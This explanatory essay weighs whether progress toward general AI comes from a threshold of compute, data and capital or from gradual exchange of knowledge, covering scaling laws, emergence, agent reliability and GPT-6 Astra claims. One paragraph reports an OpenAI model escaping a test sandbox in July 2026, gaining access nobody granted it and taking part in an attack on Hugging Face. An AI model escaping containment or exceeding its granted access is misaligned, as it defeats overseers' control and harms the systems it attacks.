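# Whether progress toward general AI depends on a threshold of compute, data and capital or on the gradual exchange of knowledge

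## The two accounts and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, though some definitions are stricter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, focuses on a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. People who expect AGI also disagree about what will bring it about. According to the resource-threshold account, AGI arrives when computing power, data and capital reach a sufficient amount. According to the knowledge-exchange account, progress toward AGI is gradual, and its pace depends on how many people, firms and machines contribute and how well they share what they know. Few authors hold either account in its pure form.

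Two hypothetical laboratories are each trying to build the most capable model they can. Laboratory A has ten times as many chips as Laboratory B, but it works alone, with its own methods and data. Laboratory B has free access to everyone's methods and data, including A's. Someone who believes the first account would expect A to build the more capable model, while someone who believes the second would expect B to do so, at least given enough time. It is hard to judge who is right without knowing what a laboratory does with chips, methods and data.

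### How developers make a large model

The systems in question are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a team that included more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of these systems into stages that often overlap.

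Developers and data workers first collect raw material from across the internet and clean it by filtering out harmful text, deleting duplicates and putting the rest into a standard format. Developers then pre-train the model. For a language model, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. This is repeated an enormous number of times, and a run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called the base model, has learned a great deal about language and the world but is a poor assistant.

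Post-training makes the model useful. It can include further training on narrower material, such as a large set of radiological images, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. The reward may come from people's judgements of the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result matches the known one. Once the model is in use, each question sets off a new round of calculation with the finished weights, which engineers call inference. Many recent systems write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, which takes more calculation per question but gives better results on hard problems in mathematics, coding and science.

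AI models require compute for training and again whenever someone uses them. *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the economy by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, builds on this difference. Training happens once, and whoever holds the weights can copy them freely, but every use requires more compute. The two kinds of compute are partly interchangeable. On the figures Epoch AI adopts, ten to a hundred times more compute during use can replace about ten times more training compute, but only over a range of a few factors of ten. If a task is too hard for the trained model even with extra compute during use, the developer has to train a bigger one.

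Data enters in bulk during pre-training and again later as human feedback and worked examples. This complicates the thought experiment, because Laboratory A's model learns from text that a huge number of outsiders wrote, so the laboratory doesn't really work alone. Money pays for all of this. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the compute for a single frontier training run costs about $500 million, and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

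Ideas about how to lay out the network, which text to throw away and what to reward determine how much a developer gets out of its other resources. Developing these ideas also takes compute, since researchers mostly find out whether a method works by training models with it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research and development takes up most of what AI companies spend on compute. A's extra chips therefore let it develop more ideas as well as train a larger model.

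### Putting chips and methods on one scale

Compute is the amount of calculation used to develop, train or run a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. FLOP per second instead measures a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that sold for about $30,000 when Epoch AI wrote *GATE*, performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand of them running at that speed for a little under four months would perform 10²⁶ operations, and the largest training runs had probably exceeded that total by 2025.

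Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same result with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated its speed from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. The compute necessary for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Effective compute combines the two quantities:

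effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the methods

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had already made this calculation in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute behind the largest experiments by a 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

Suppose laboratory A trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and laboratory B with 10²⁵, and the efficiency of A's methods is set at 1. If what B has learned from other people makes its methods four times as efficient as A's, B has 4 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP, and A is still ahead by a factor of 2.5. B draws level only when its methods are ten times as efficient. At the rate that Ho and colleagues measured, that is a lead of about 27 months (17 to 47 months across their confidence interval). Such a lead would be hard to gain over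 a competitor with ten times the chips for experiments, though the idea is not absurd if A has truly cut itself off from outside knowledge. The rate is also historical and covers only pre-training.

A deeper problem with the sum is that it treats efficiency as one number that holds at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small networks of two designs: the LSTM, which was standard for language before 2017, and the transformer, which underlies most leading models now. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level, which takes more compute. Smaller refinements to the transformer since 2017 together gave about the same benefit at every scale they tried. Their largest networks had fewer than 30 million weights,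 so applying these results to frontier models is extrapolation. But if the pattern holds, some of the most valuable methods help B less than A, even when B gets them for free.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its effective-compute framework leaves out how much data a developer has and how good it is. The calculation therefore omits half of B's advantage in the thought experiment, the free access to everyone's data.

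### What drives progress, and what shape it has

The debate over the two accounts tends to conflate two questions. The first is whether progress comes mainly from resources or from the exchange of knowledge. The second is whether there is a critical point at which things change sharply or only gradual progress. An answer to the first doesn't settle the second, so there are four possible positions.

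Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, comes about as close as anyone to describing a pure resource threshold. At a conference in Riyadh in October 2024, he predicted an AI with 10,000 times the brainpower of a human by 2035. He said it would require 400 gigawatts of power, 200 million AI chips and $9 trillion, according to Techzine's *Nine trillion dollar investment in ‘Super-AI’ isn’t that much, says SoftBank CEO*. (Reuters' *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035* (2024) gives $900 trillion, but 200 million chips at $30,000 apiece come to $6 trillion, so $9 trillion looks like the right figure.) His numbers had grown by July 2026, when he thought that meeting the demand for AI would take $5 trillion a year, as Ono reported in *Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward* (2026). Son was talking about superintelligence, a system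 far beyond any person, and estimating its price is not quite the same as claiming that little happens until the full amount is spent. Epoch AI traces an older version of that claim, that large breakthroughs would come once raw computing power neared certain levels, to Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agrees with Son about what drives progress but describes its course differently. In *Three Observations*, an essay of February 2025, he wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Going from 1 unit of resources to 10 would then bring the same gain as going from 10 to 100. Each further gain of that size takes ten times the resources of the one before, and no particular amount acts as a threshold. A few months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he described technological progress as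 "one smooth curve". Shah and colleagues similarly assume that general abilities will not leap while inputs such as compute and research effort rise gradually, but they put no limit on speed in calendar time. If AI systems begin to automate research, the inputs themselves could grow very fast, and progress that is smooth relative to those inputs could look explosive to people living through it.

Authors who treat exchange as the driver of progress are harder to find. The clearest case is James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who hold that intelligence itself grows through exchange. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more explicit about whether progress is gradual or crosses a threshold. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that AGI would mark no discontinuity in what AI systems are like or in their impact, and that many complementary innovations would still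 have to follow. Progress is then gradual and depends on many contributors, but they are describing the spread of AI and its effects more than the growth of its abilities.

Of the four combinations, exchange with a threshold has the fewest examples. *Worldview iPeople*, an essay for the Future Fund's AI worldview prize, comes close. It suggests that the hardware for AGI may already exist and that only the knowledge of how to program it is missing. On that view, AGI would arrive when the last piece of knowledge did. But the essay is about creating knowledge, not sharing it. A purer example would be a population of AI systems whose joint ability jumps once they coordinate well enough.

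| | Threshold | Gradual climb |
|---|---|---|
| **Resources drive progress** | Masayoshi Son, as reported by Techzine | Sam Altman, in *Three Observations* |
| **Exchange drives progress** | *Worldview iPeople* (a loose fit) | Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AGI is not a milestone* (a partial fit) |

The resource-threshold account, which is Son's, is in the top left cell, and the knowledge-exchange account is in the bottom right. Evidence that progress is smooth counts against Son's account, but it does not help decide between the knowledge-exchange account and Altman's, which is in the top right. Evidence that resources matter enormously does not help decide between Son's account and Altman's.

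### Three senses of "depends on"

Both accounts make claims about what progress depends on, and the phrase has at least three meanings.

An input may be necessary, meaning that there is no progress without it. Both accounts are right in this fairly trivial sense. Training a large model requires chips and also other people's knowledge, since the training text consists of that knowledge and the methods build on decades of published research.

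A far stronger claim is that an input is sufficient, meaning that enough of it brings AGI whatever else happens. Exchange can't be sufficient by itself, because a group without chips can't train a model, however much it knows. Whether resources are sufficient is disputed. The forum essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* argues that they are not, because scaling up existing models will not solve six problems, among them continual learning, generalization and reliability. It also claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence on reliability at least. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which the length of software task that AI agents complete 80% of the time doubled roughly every seven months. Even if the essay is wrong about progress, it could still be right that resources are not sufficient.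 The answer also depends heavily on how the resources may be used. The claim that enough compute will produce AGI is much easier to believe if some of that compute can be used for experiments that find better methods than if it can only be used with today's methods.

An input may also be binding, meaning that its shortage currently limits progress and more of the others would help little. The forum question *To what extent is AGI bottlenecked on data, compute, insight* uses this sense when it compares the value of ten times the compute, or twenty times the data, with that of one massive insight. The binding input can differ between laboratories. Laboratory B, which has every known method but few chips, would gain most from more chips, while Laboratory A might gain more from a month of reading B's notes than from another warehouse of hardware. The binding input can also change over time. Training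 compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. If revenue disappoints and investors pull back, that growth will slow, and further gains will have to come more from better algorithms.

The two accounts can therefore both be true. Compute might be necessary throughout and be the binding input for a decade, and the circulation of methods might then become the binding input, without either ever being sufficient. The claims that AGI depends on compute and that it depends on shared knowledge contradict each other only if "depends on" has the same sense in both and both are about the same period.

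## Three kinds of threshold: in inputs, in abilities and in effects

The word "threshold" has three meanings in this debate. Masayoshi Son's 200 million chips are a threshold in the inputs to an AI system. A model crosses a threshold in abilities when it suddenly solves a kind of problem that every earlier model failed to solve. Someone who expects AGI to upend the economy within months is predicting a threshold in effects. A person can believe in any one of these thresholds and reject the other two.

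An input threshold is the minimum amount of a resource that a developer needs to build a system with a given ability, using a given set of methods. The resource is usually compute or money, but in some theories of how cultures accumulate knowledge it is the number of people. An ability threshold is a narrow range of inputs, or a short period of time, over which performance on a task rises from near zero to near perfect. An effect threshold is a narrow range of ability over which the consequences for the economy, security or the balance of power change sharply.

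Even a smooth curve has input thresholds. On Sam Altman's logarithmic curve, enough resources will take a model past any pass mark, but a model just below the mark is almost as good as one just above it. An input threshold therefore doesn't imply an ability threshold. A new method can also raise ability suddenly while compute and spending stay the same, so an ability threshold doesn't require an input threshold.

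Effects can also jump without a jump in ability. Suppose translation software gets slightly better every year, until correcting its output costs less than hiring a translator. Many clients might then switch within a few months, even though the software improved no faster that year than in any other.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei and colleagues popularised the idea of sudden abilities in June 2022, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept from physics to computer science, quotes this definition. For tasks that a model attempts from a few examples in its prompt, they more specifically called an ability emergent if models perform no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. *Agentic Large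 Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding tasks among such abilities. This seemed to support the resource-threshold account, since a developer who spent slightly too little would apparently get none of the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets about 3% of the answers right. At 70% per digit it gets about 17%, and at 90% it gets about 59%, so steady improvement on single digits produces a steep rise in the test score. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Schaeffer and colleagues found smooth, predictable curves instead of sharp jumps when they used measures such as the probability that a model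 gives to each correct fragment of text.

This is a good reason to doubt that something strange happens inside a model at a critical size, but it doesn't rule out ability thresholds. A person who wants the product of two numbers has little use for an answer with four of five digits correct, so the harsh measure may be the one that matters in practice.

Later research has also questioned whether marking explains all of the jumps. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which sharp jumps persist under continuous measures. It favours the explanation that a model performs at chance on a hard task until its pre-training loss, which is its average error in predicting text, falls below a critical value. If that's right, the threshold is in the loss, and compute is only one way to reach it. Algorithmic progress would therefore keep lowering the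 amount of compute needed, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold set at a fixed number of chips.

Sudden changes also occur in small models. The same review describes an analysis by Olsson and colleagues of 34 transformers. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after training on about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (fragments of text). Before that, the earlier parts of a text did little to improve the models' predictions of what came next. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuities in very small models. Both findings concern changes inside small networks and don't by themselves show that general intelligence would jump.

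*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives another, more ordinary explanation. Larger models get predictably better at using the examples in a prompt, and they gain more from post-training that teaches them to follow instructions. Many apparently separate abilities might appear at around the same scale because they all draw on these two general skills. Some authors also call an ability emergent simply because nobody trained the model for it, whether or not it appears suddenly.

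Whether an ability seems emergent also depends on which models people have seen. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) imagines a world in which people had only used models large enough to have all the abilities in question. They would not know that smaller models fail, so they would not call the abilities emergent. Conversely, if a laboratory releases two models that are very different in scale, smooth progress between them can look like a leap.

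### How small gains in reliability add up

Long tasks show most clearly how a smooth improvement can produce a sudden ability. Take an AI agent, a model that works through a task step by step using tools such as a web browser. Assume that each step succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

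n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps when p = 0.99 and about 693 steps when p = 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

| Success per step | Length completed half the time | Chance of completing a 200-step task |
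|---|---|---|
| 96% | 17 steps | 0.03% |
| 98% | 34 steps | 2% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 13% |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 82% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 98% |

An employer who only has 200-step jobs would find the agent useless at 98% and quite useful at 99.9%. A researcher tracking the same agent in the middle column would see no sudden change, because the length roughly doubles whenever the error rate halves. The employer's threshold is real, but where it falls depends on the length of the job.

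When an agent becomes useful also depends on how often it has to succeed. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a half-life model of AI agents, which measures a task by how long a person would need rather than by its number of steps. It assumes that the agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task. If it completes one-hour tasks half the time, it completes two-hour tasks a quarter of the time. The same agent would manage 80% success only on tasks of up to about 19 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of under a minute. Someone who requires 99% success would therefore put the arrival of a useful agent much later than someone who accepts 50%.

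Both calculations are weak in assuming a constant failure rate, because agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent fails at 1% of its steps but repairs nine failures out of ten, its effective failure rate is 0.1%, and the task length rises from 69 steps to 693 without any single step becoming more reliable. An agent that learns to check its own work could therefore make something close to a real jump.

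Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent succeeds at 99.9% of steps in half of its tasks and at 98% in the other half. It would complete a quarter of all 693-step tasks, but using the average failure rate, we would predict fewer than one in a thousand. A constant failure rate fitted to short tasks can therefore badly underestimate how often an agent will complete long ones.

### Why Kapoor and Narayanan expect no sudden effects

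In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that AGI has almost nothing in common with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had gone off, and it affected the war at once. They think people could doubt whether AGI had arrived, and that its arrival would not have immediate effects.

Kapoor and Narayanan first deny that there is an observable point at which a system becomes AGI. Some definitions refer to a system's effects, such as outperforming people at most valuable work. But whether an AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, so a laboratory can't find out by testing the AI alone. Other definitions refer to what goes on inside the system, which is hard to observe. The most common kind refers to test scores, which developers can raise without making the system much more useful. Kapoor and Narayanan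 infer that people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect.

Their next premise is that new technology takes decades to spread, as electricity, computing and the internet did. Firms have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to change laws. Growth also depends on the weakest sector, so cheaper cognitive work in one part of the economy may only expose a bottleneck in another. If they are right, even an ability that appeared overnight would affect the economy slowly.

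The last premise separates capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People decide how much power a system has by choosing what to connect it to and what it may do unsupervised. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore reject the idea that people can no longer stay in control once capability passes a critical level. They expect business incentives, backed by regulation where necessary, to favour oversight.

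The premise about diffusion has a lot of historical support, but the one about power looks weaker after the summer of 2026. In July an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* reports that around 700 agents were involved and that OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity only days later. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman conceded that the agents had found very creative ways out of their sandbox. They got access that nobody had given them because they were good at breaking into computers, so in this field a capability can be a source of power. Better sandboxes might restore the distinction between capability and power, but only as long as engineers stay ahead of the models.

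The strongest reply to the premise about diffusion is that automated AI research wouldn't have to wait for diffusion. Technology spreads slowly because many organisations have to change how they work, but AI research takes place inside a few companies that already own the chips and write the software. If AI systems could do all of this research, a developer could use them to build better ones without persuading hospitals or law firms to adopt anything. Toner (2026), who thinks people should drop the term AGI and name specific milestones, lists fully automated AI research as a milestone that could lead to an intelligence explosion.

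AI is already improving its own inputs in small ways. OpenAI used a model to help design its Jalapeño chip, and Brockman told Stratechery that with a month to go the team let the model keep optimising instead of stopping to study its changes. The engineers later found that it had made improvements from their own list that they would never have got to. This saved useful labour, but it is far from fully automated research.

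Kapoor and Narayanan expect other bottlenecks to remain, including compute, cost, researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas, and data that developers can get only by interacting with the real world. They concede that they could be wrong. They think recursive self-improvement might be possible and might bring some discontinuities in impact, so they want early-warning systems for it.

So it matters a lot how much AI research needs from the world outside the laboratory. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan tells Ajeya Cotra that agents will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, and that this limits the speed of progress. Cotra asks whether they could instead learn in fields where data is easy to collect and transfer the skill. Narayanan's position is close to the knowledge-exchange account, because people outside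 the laboratory hold the missing knowledge. If the transfer Cotra describes works well, he and Kapoor could be right about the economy but wrong about the pace of progress inside AI companies.

### The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it had in an agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He told Stratechery that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next model would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said outright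 that AGI had arrived.

Neither of them gave a definition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, objected to Huang's omission, as Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports. OpenAI's Charter does define AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But OpenAI does not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra is AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

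Most of the excitement was about one test, ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. It puts an agent into an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. The best model in an early ranking scored 0.50%, according to R&D World, and GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, the software that controls what a model can remember and do. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and compresses long histories.

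The widely shared comparison, 99.9% against 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mixes the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% on the standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol had scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own test with retained reasoning and compressed histories, so on roughly that basis the rise was from 38.3% to 99.9%. Either way, the jump between consecutive models is very large. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, called it "a meaningful step change" in a statement quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

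An input threshold is a much less certain explanation for the jump. Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, and better memory raised its score by 37 percentage points, to 99.9%, with no extra training. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098. According to TNW, an older model, Claude Opus 5, went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Some of what looked like a missing ability was evidently the lack of a good way to keep notes.

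The jump was also narrow. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and Sol 65.7%, according to Business Standard. TNW reports that Astra scored the same as its predecessor on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Even on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the ARC series, the score rose only from 92.5% to 95.0%, according to ARC Prize's results page. By November 2026 the same page listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 97% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, while the newest entries from xAI and DeepSeek were at about 10% and 6%.

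ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to TNW, ARC Prize said it was "not claiming" that Astra met this standard, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was still lacking. ARC Prize's test environments are bounded and deterministic, unlike much of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, thought the model was impressive but likewise expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks.

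The AGI Society, which is linked to a research conference and a journal on the subject, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) on 10 September. The society wrote that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, so it compared Astra with many proposed ones, from Alan Turing's imitation game onward. It found evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence but no direct evaluation of others. One proposed test, by Marcus and Miles Brundage, sets ten varied tasks and treats success at eight as strong evidence of generality. By Marcus's count, Astra had succeeded at one or two, Business Today reports. The society also declined to credit Astra with a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics, because a more capable internal model had produced it.

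Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that a company's declaration of AGI would not be actionable, and with the Microsoft clause gone, Brockman's remarks triggered nothing. OpenAI did act on a narrower threshold. Astra was its first model to reach the level that its safety framework calls Critical for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. According to Business Standard, OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users.

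## The argument that enough compute, data and capital will produce general AI

The resource-threshold account rests on four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. A model's performance improves predictably as its developer adds compute and data.
2. General intelligence lies at some finite point along that line of improvement.
3. Companies can buy enough resources to reach that point within a few decades at most.
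4. Today's methods, with ordinary refinements, can get there. No missing idea blocks the way.

If all four claims are true, there is an input threshold for AGI. They don't imply that ability jumps suddenly when a developer crosses it, so Sam Altman could accept them as easily as Masayoshi Son could.

### Performance improves predictably with resources

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published the best-known one. They trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

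L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from its limited training. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

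Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in about equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and over four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks, and researchers now call the equal-proportion rule the Chinchilla scaling law.

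Some of the published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart by matching the colour of each dot to the colour scale. The published formula didn't match these points well, partly because the paper gave rounded constants and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. They also noticed that the confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their corrected version is:

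L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The last two terms together are the reducible error, which more resources can shrink. If a developer divides compute between size and text in the best way, the reducible error is proportional to C^(−0.178), where C is training compute and the exponent is αβ / (α + β). Ten times more compute therefore multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.178), or about 0.66, which is a cut of 34%. Halving it takes about 49 times more compute. Starting from approximately Chinchilla's budget, the formula gives:

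| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ | 0.156 | 1.973 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 6 × 10²⁶ | 0.046 | 1.863 |
| 6 × 10²⁷ | 0.030 | 1.847 |

Each row of the table cuts the reducible error by the same 34%, so the table shows no threshold at which a little more compute suddenly reduces the loss much more. The loss approaches 1.8172 without reaching it, so the curve has no endpoint either. Anyone who claims that AGI arrives at a particular amount of compute needs other evidence for that amount.

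Altman's claim in *Three Observations* that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources is similar to the Chinchilla formula but not equivalent to it. In his account every tenfold increase in resources brings the same gain, whereas the first one in the table lowers the loss by 0.053 and the last by only 0.015. The two agree if we measure intelligence by the logarithm of the reducible error, so that cutting the error by a third always counts as one step. But that is a choice of scale, and the formula gives no reason to think that each step adds the same amount of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Altman also counts the compute used to answer questions, which the Chinchilla formula leaves out.

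The advice on how to divide a compute budget has held up well, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it after perturbing the original analysis in various ways. Predictions of how much compute it takes to reach a given loss are less reliable. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally fitted, halving the reducible error would take about 88 times as much compute, instead of 49 times.

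This problem goes beyond one faulty fit. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training results and searched for other curves that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of this spread comes from sloppy fitting, which better software could remove. But in an artificial example, two curves both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

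An error of that size matters less to a forecast if compute is growing fast. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it grows 14-fold in about 14 months and 146-fold in about 26 months. A forecaster could misjudge the compute by either factor and be off by only a couple of years.

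A more serious objection is that a low loss isn't valuable in itself. In *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), an essay written as a debate between two invented characters, the sceptic points out that models already predict text better than people do, yet we don't call them generally intelligent for that reason. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities as long as their training data has the same composition, even when their size or design differs, which supports a link between loss and ability. However, that link varies widely from task to task, and on some tasks a lower loss doesn't improve performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research that found benchmark scores to be noisy and only weakly related to pre-training loss. Some abilities may also appear abruptly, as the debate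 over emergence suggests.

The formula also covers only pre-training. According to Genewein and colleagues, later stages of training, which often use reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have started to use as much compute as pre-training, and even more. The best-tested scaling law therefore applies to a shrinking share of the compute developers use. The evidence supports the premise well for average error in predicting text, but less well for the abilities that would make a system an AGI.

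### General intelligence lies at a finite point

The best evidence for this premise is the human brain. It has a limited number of cells and one lifetime to learn in, so a finite amount of computation is evidently enough for general intelligence, though the amount is much harder to determine.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is the most detailed attempt to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main approach started with the brain and derived the compute for a training run in three steps.

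She estimated that the model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP to run for one subjective second, the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. She set this at ten times her central estimate for the brain because engineers' designs may be cruder than evolution's.

Neural networks typically perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per weight each time they run. To keep up with human speech, reading and reactions, the model would have to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. That gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ weights. Cotra centred her estimate of the model's size on 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

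**Training the model.** She multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of weights. K·P^α is the number of data points that a model of that size has to learn from, with K and α estimated from how existing networks learn (this α is not the one in the Chinchilla formula). H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. H is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for a skill such as running a company. A horizon a million times longer means training takes a million times more compute. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

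She split this estimate into short, medium and long horizons and added three other anchors, which start from different biological facts. Epoch AI summarises the results:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much compute as a brain performs by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, H from 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
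| Medium horizon | H from 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | H from 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the compute of nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of these estimates are too low. The evolution anchor sounds far more precise than it is, because Cotra reached it by assuming that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

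To estimate when enough compute would be available, Cotra assumed that methods would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Cotra also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country. Under the model, the probability of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

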